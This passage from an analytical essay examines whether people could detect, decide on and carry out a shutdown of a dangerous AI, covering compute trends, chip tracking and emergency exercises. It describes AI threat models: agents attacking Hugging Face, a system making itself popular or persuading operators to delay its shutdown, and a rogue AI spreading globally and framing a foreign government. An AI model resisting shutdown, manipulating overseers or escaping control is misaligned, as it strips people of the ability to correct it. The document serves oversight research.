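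The taps and sensors that Baker and colleagues propose for checking treaties rely on the same idea, but simple devices are not enough on their own. A power meter is easy to understand, but working out from its readings whether a data centre did the work it declared takes a detailed model of the chips and the software. Both sides would also need small computer clusters that they trusted. Simple devices can therefore limit or stop an AI, but they reveal little about what it is thinking or planning, and restricting it to a slow link doesn't prevent it from sending a very persuasive lie in a written answer.

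The building around the devices can also make them ineffective. A breaker is useless if there is a second power line that the inspectors don't know about, so they have to check every cable and doorway as well as the breaker. That is tedious, but people know how to do it. Ruling out a physical effect that nobody has thought of is harder. It would help to connect two switches in series, with different designs and manufacturers, because either could cut the power if the other failed.

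The argument is fairly convincing for a system in a known building. If it holds, engineers should rely first on the breaker and the slow link, and treat locks inside the chips as an extra layer. It doesn't apply to chips in places nobody has inspected, where a built-in lock may be the only protection.

### Tests that would help

People can't test any of this against a superintelligence, but they can test whether weak inspectors can catch strong attackers. The best available chip engineers, working with the most capable AI models, could hide alterations in some devices and leave others unaltered. Competent technicians with older instruments and no AI would inspect the devices, starting with breakers, moving on to switch panels and small signature checkers, and finishing with whole chips.

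The organisers would need hundreds of devices, because the inspectors would have to find all of 300 altered breakers before the organisers could be 95 per cent confident that the inspectors would miss fewer than 1 per cent of similar alterations. The organisers would also have to count how many clean breakers the inspectors rejected, because an inspector who rejected every breaker would also catch all the altered ones.

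Repeating the contest every year, with the latest AI models attacking and equally skilled inspectors defending, would be the most informative part. If the inspectors kept finding every altered breaker while the attackers improved enormously, that would be evidence that simplicity protects the weaker side. If they began to miss some, engineers would know to stop relying on breakers of that kind. Neither result would settle what a superintelligence could do, but a steady record over several generations of models would be much stronger evidence than an argument from common sense.

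Cryptographers could track progress in a similar way, because most ciphers repeat the same scrambling step many times and researchers routinely attack versions with fewer steps. Anthropic reports practical attacks on 13 of the 24 steps of LEA, a cipher for small devices, and on 6 of the 32 steps of another cipher, Serpent. It has also worked with three universities on CryptanalysisBench, a set of ciphers for measuring how well AI models can break them. If models broke two more steps of a cipher every year, designers would have some warning before the whole cipher failed, though a sudden mathematical insight could still break it without warning.

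CIRG also wants AI companies to publish their failed attacks: what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. A cipher that has withstood a billion dollars' worth of attacks by the best models is a safer choice for a chip lock than one that has only withstood attacks by people. The companies would have to be sure that the models were attacking as well as they could.

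## Will people use the switch, and can they keep it?

Even if operators can find a dangerous AI and their switch works, somebody still has to decide to use it, possibly on weak evidence and despite enormous losses. The switch also has to stay useful for as long as people need it, while AI gets cheaper to build and chips spread to more places.

### What a shutdown costs the company

Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown disrupts a company's operations and sets it back against competitors. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing bill at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $110 million a day. A company with a bill that size that stopped all its models for a day would waste much of that money and lose a day's revenue.

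The company also bears only part of the harm from carrying on. Suppose a warning has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being real, and stopping for a day costs the company $110 million. The disaster would cost the world $1 trillion, of which the company would bear $50 billion. Stopping avoids an expected loss of $1 billion for the world but only $50 million for the company, so the company does better to carry on. Stricter liability would narrow this gap, but no company can pay more than it owns. Cheaper ways of stopping might help more, since pausing one suspicious test costs very little.

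Other industries have had working switches that people were slow to use. On 6 July 1988 a gas explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, began a disaster that killed 167 people. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, shared pipelines with it and kept pumping after the fire started, which fed the flames. Restarting production would have taken days and cost a lot, and Claymore's manager didn't have permission from the company's control centre to stop.

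In July 2010 an oil pipeline owned by Enbridge burst in Michigan. Alarms went off in the control room, but staff blamed them on a gap in the column of oil and restarted the pumps twice to clear it. They didn't accept that the pipe had burst until 17 hours later, when an employee of a local gas company phoned. About 81 per cent of the spilled oil escaped during the restarts. Enbridge already required staff to shut the line down if they couldn't resolve such an alarm within 10 minutes.

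That rule resembles the 30-minute rule OpenAI adopted after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had also rebuilt a crashed service and resumed its tests without understanding the cause. A time limit doesn't help if staff can explain the alarm away, so it would be sensible to make restarting harder than stopping. Any one person on shift could be allowed to stop a system, but several people, including someone from outside the team, would have to agree to restart it.

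### When people depend on the system

In March 2026, after a dispute over how the US military could use Anthropic's models, the Pentagon gave its staff and contractors six months to stop using them. Fortune (2026) quotes a Pentagon official describing the "whoa moment" when its leaders realised how much they depended on one supplier. Until shortly before then, Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon allowed in classified settings.

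Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that swapping one model for another takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that some staff deliberately delayed the change, and others went back to doing Claude's work by hand in Excel. The head of one contractor said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* reports that a Pentagon memo allowed exemptions for critical work with "no viable alternative".

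Even so, by September the Pentagon expected to have all its classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Dependence seems to have slowed the withdrawal without preventing it. But the Pentagon had months and could turn to rival models. In a real emergency, officials might have hours and might have to stop several companies' models at once. On the other hand, many of the staff who resisted thought the order was foolish, and would probably have moved faster if they had thought Claude was dangerous.

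Ordinary users can get attached to a model too. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, but reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. One user quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* said the model had helped with anxiety and depression. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, when only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it. A system that wanted to stay on could deliberately make itself popular, though nothing suggests that GPT-4o was trying to save itself, and this wasn't a safety emergency.

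Hospitals and banks raise a harder problem, because stopping their AI could itself hurt people. When the AI that checks a bank's payments for fraud goes down, the bank has to stop the payments or let them through unchecked. It could prepare by keeping an older model or a manual procedure ready. Regulators could measure the problem by having essential services work without their main AI for a day and counting what fails. If they repeated the test every year and the number of failures kept growing, people would be losing the ability to use the switch even though it still worked.

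Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe how such delegation could gradually reduce people's influence over their own institutions. In their view, the loss becomes permanent only if people no longer have a realistic way to take their decisions back. A practised fallback is therefore worth having even if nobody ever needs it.

### Deciding that it is an emergency

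Nitzberg points out in Hall's article that people might have to decide before they have all the information. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), also finds no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. Without a threshold, anyone who would lose money from a shutdown can argue that the evidence isn't strong enough yet.

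RAND also ran four exercises in 2025 to see how officials might handle such a crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Current or former US government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four groups, including seven at the most senior level, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. In each two-hour session, the players acted as the president's top national security advisers.

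In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. The players had to advise the president on whom to blame, how to respond and how to prevent another attack. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories. They didn't communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

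The players couldn't settle on a response without knowing who the attacker was. If it was China, they would treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they would want a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. Mobilising against China would make that help very hard to get, so wrongly blaming China in the first week could ruin the response in the second week.

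They also didn't know which systems to shut down, whether the government could organise a large shutdown, or how much harm it would do. Two groups discussed the public's role and couldn't agree on it. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others worried that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. The players found some steps that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

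Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue AI. That is weak evidence about shutdowns in general, because the scenario assumed the agents had already spread worldwide. The exercises are better evidence about how people decide. Experienced officials wanted to know who was responsible before they acted, and a capable AI could exploit that by making its attack look like a foreign government's.

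The players asked for a prepared plan, a way to shut down particular systems, faster analysis of AI models, secure communications, backups for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China. Somani and colleagues recommend several measures that would help people to decide sooner:

- Governments and developers should agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it.
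- Developers should set out who must be told at each stage of an incident, and practise this regularly.
- Governments should consider making companies report incidents, and should protect employees who raise the alarm.
- Developers should prepare ways to contain a system that are fast and flexible.

These are sensible, but a company could follow all of them and still wait too long. It would help if companies also published how many serious alerts they had, how many led to a shutdown and how long each decision took. If staff almost never stopped anything, even in drills with ambiguous evidence, nobody should expect them to in a real emergency.

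### When the system argues back

A superintelligence might talk people out of shutting it down. In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a computer and tried to persuade other people to let it out, using only typed messages. He succeeded in three of five games, although the other players had expected to refuse. He never published the conversations, and five games don't prove much. But an AI that wanted to avoid shutdown would have an easier job than Yudkowsky, because it would only have to persuade people to wait.

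It might not even have to lie, since it could truthfully tell an operator that hospitals were relying on it and that the last three alarms were false. Operators could protect themselves by agreeing in advance on the conditions for a shutdown and by keeping the people who make the decision from talking to the system. A chip that stops without regular permission would also help, because someone would have to act to keep the system running.

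Persuasion could also work on the public. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that AI companies may use their own models to campaign against restrictions, and cites a case in which a company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics.

### Less compute for the same ability

People may also find the switch hard to keep. Hardware is easiest to control when a dangerous AI needs a huge number of chips, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a task that takes *N* chips now will take *N*/*r*ᵗ chips after *t* years. If *r* is 3, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need 10,000/3⁵, or about 41, after five years.

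The current rate may well be faster than that. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets about sixtyfold from one way of averaging the data and sixteenfold from another. The difference matters a great deal for a rule like MIRI's, which would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s undeclared:

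| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed after five years, starting from 10,000 | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 313 | 9.3 years |
| Threefold | 41 | 5.9 years |
| Tenfold | Less than 1 | 2.8 years |
| Fiftyfold | Less than 1 | 1.6 years |

The table assumes that the chips don't get any faster and that the training run takes equally long each time.

Researchers usually make these estimates by picking a level of ability, finding the models that reached it with the least compute at different dates, and measuring how quickly the required compute fell. The results are shaky because there are few models to compare and companies often keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI also gives two reasons to doubt that small clusters benefit as much as the estimates suggest.

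First, some improvements work better at large scale. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a tiny training run, and 26 times less in a run about 30 times larger. Second, much of the progress seems to come from better training data, some of which is produced by larger models. A secret project could use published models to produce such data, but it would progress more slowly if nobody was building better ones. Researchers could test both points by training small models with each year's methods, with and without data from larger models.

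Running a model also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold. At that threefold rate, in three years about five chips could run a model as capable as one that needs 125 today. A search for hidden copies would then have to cover far more machines.

Governments could slow all this by restricting research, and Barnett thinks they would have to do so to restrain AI for more than a few months. That would be much harder once AI could do the research itself. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), more capable AI speeds up the research that produces its successors. During an unrestrained takeoff, the first half of the climb in capability takes about 15 months and the second half about three. These figures are calculated from assumptions, but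 they show how a government that waited for a clear sign of danger might have very little time left.

### Chips in more places

Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips exchange results after every step. Newer methods let each site work alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging results, so ordinary internet connections may be fast enough. Barnett notes that both leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing better versions. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the number of chips allowed, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled group could probably disguise it. Public trials would show how urgent this is. Inspectors would have a serious problem if a hundred small sites could train a leading model only ten times more slowly than one large site.

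The number of untracked chips is also likely to grow. Smugglers leave no proper records, armed forces may refuse to declare their chips, and a government that expects a ban may stockpile them. Even tracking nearly all chips may not be enough. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that the world's installed compute doubles every six months. If inspectors always missed 1 per cent of it, the missing part would be 64 times larger after three years. If efficiency also tripled each year, that missing part could do 1,728 times as much work as today's missing 1 per cent.

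Barnett would have manufacturers sell fewer chips directly to small buyers, who would rent them through the cloud instead. Officials could measure how many chips are unaccounted for by comparing manufacturers' sales with the chips that inspectors can find. The worst case is that an ordinary gaming card becomes powerful enough to train a dangerous model, since people already own enormous numbers of these cards.

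New chip factories are less of a worry for now. Barnett points out that chipmaking is among the most complex industrial processes ever developed, and that new methods have historically taken decades to mature. Governments can also limit exports of the machines these factories need. The main figure to watch is the number of advanced AI chips made in factories that would refuse inspection.

Barnett finds no clear "points of no return". Nobody knows, for example, how many untracked chips would be too many. Governments can reverse some mistakes, such as a refusal to allow inspections, but they can't make researchers forget a more efficient training method. Barnett therefore recommends acting early, which seems right for cheap measures such as counting chips. The uncertainty is a weaker argument for a worldwide halt, because governments could also have more time to act than Barnett fears.

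### Data centres in orbit

On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission allowed SpaceX to put up to a million data-centre satellites into orbit. The company must launch the first by November 2033, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) lists other plans, including 51,600 satellites from Blue Origin and a Google project that could begin launching in 2027.

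*Glass Box at Orbit* (2026) argues that people can't take a data centre in orbit offline as they can one on the ground, because it works on its own for 86 minutes of each orbit. This overstates the difficulty when the satellite responds to commands, because the operator could stop it at the next contact. Even a wait of 86 minutes is much shorter than OpenAI's staff took to begin stopping their agents in July. The main problem is a satellite that doesn't respond to commands, since nobody can go up and unplug it. Laser links could also let satellites exchange data without using networks on the ground. A missile could destroy a satellite, but it would scatter dangerous debris, and no country has enough missiles to destroy a million satellites.

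Satellites have some advantages for people trying to keep control. Radar and telescopes can track them, so an owner can't easily hide one. Radiation damages their electronics, and replacements have to go up on rockets that people control. Satellites are also a good place for a dead man's switch, such as a simple timer that disconnects the solar panels unless a signed message arrives every few hours. Regulators could require this before launch and then test it by withholding the message from a few satellites in orbit. Without such a switch, moving AI into space would make it much harder to stop, even though it would be easier to find.

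### Factories that don't need people

Today, people could slowly defeat a hostile AI by refusing to supply parts and power or make repairs. If machines took over all that work, people would lose this option, and Ellen's theory about self-sufficient machinery would start to apply.

Withholding new chips would be a very slow way to stop an AI. Suppose it holds 10,000 chips and 10 per cent fail each year. It would have about 5,900 after five years, but if it became three times more efficient every year, those chips would do the work of about 1.4 million of today's. Withholding power or cooling would work much better, because a data centre can fail within hours or days without them. So it matters most that people keep doing the jobs that, left undone, would quickly stop a data centre. The AI might still pay or deceive people into doing those jobs, which is easier if they don't know who is hiring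 them.

Companies could find out how far this has gone by estimating how long each data centre, power station and chip factory would run if every worker went home. They could partly check these estimates in planned trials. If the times grew from days to months, governments would have good reason to protect a few essential human jobs, even if machines could do them more cheaply.

### Why control might last longer

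Small models are becoming more capable, but the most capable models still need more compute each year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Developers have used their efficiency gains to build stronger models, so the first superintelligence will probably come from a very large site that people already know about.

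That would give governments some time. If the model took 100,000 chips to train, a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would bring the requirement down to 16 in about four years, and a threefold gain in about eight. Governments would lose this time if somebody stole the weights, because a thief needs only enough chips to run the model. They would have more time if small clusters turned out to benefit much less from new methods. The best check would be to record how long people with small clusters take to match each leading model.

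Efficiency also helps the defenders. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares better algorithms to having more chips. If governments and large companies have a thousand times as much compute as a rogue system, and both sides become ten times more efficient, the defenders still have a thousandfold advantage. They could use that extra compute to find security flaws first, watch for intruders and search for hidden copies.

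This argument is strong where attack and defence are a contest, as they often are in computer security. It is much weaker where an attacker only needs a fixed level of ability, such as enough to design a dangerous virus, because a larger fleet elsewhere doesn't undo the design. The defenders would also need AI they could trust, and a superintelligence that had turned against its owners might be running on most of their chips. Researchers could measure the defenders' advantage by testing AI attackers against AI defenders that have a hundred times the compute, and repeating the test with each new generation of models. If the attackers won more often each time, having the larger fleet would not be enough to keep control.
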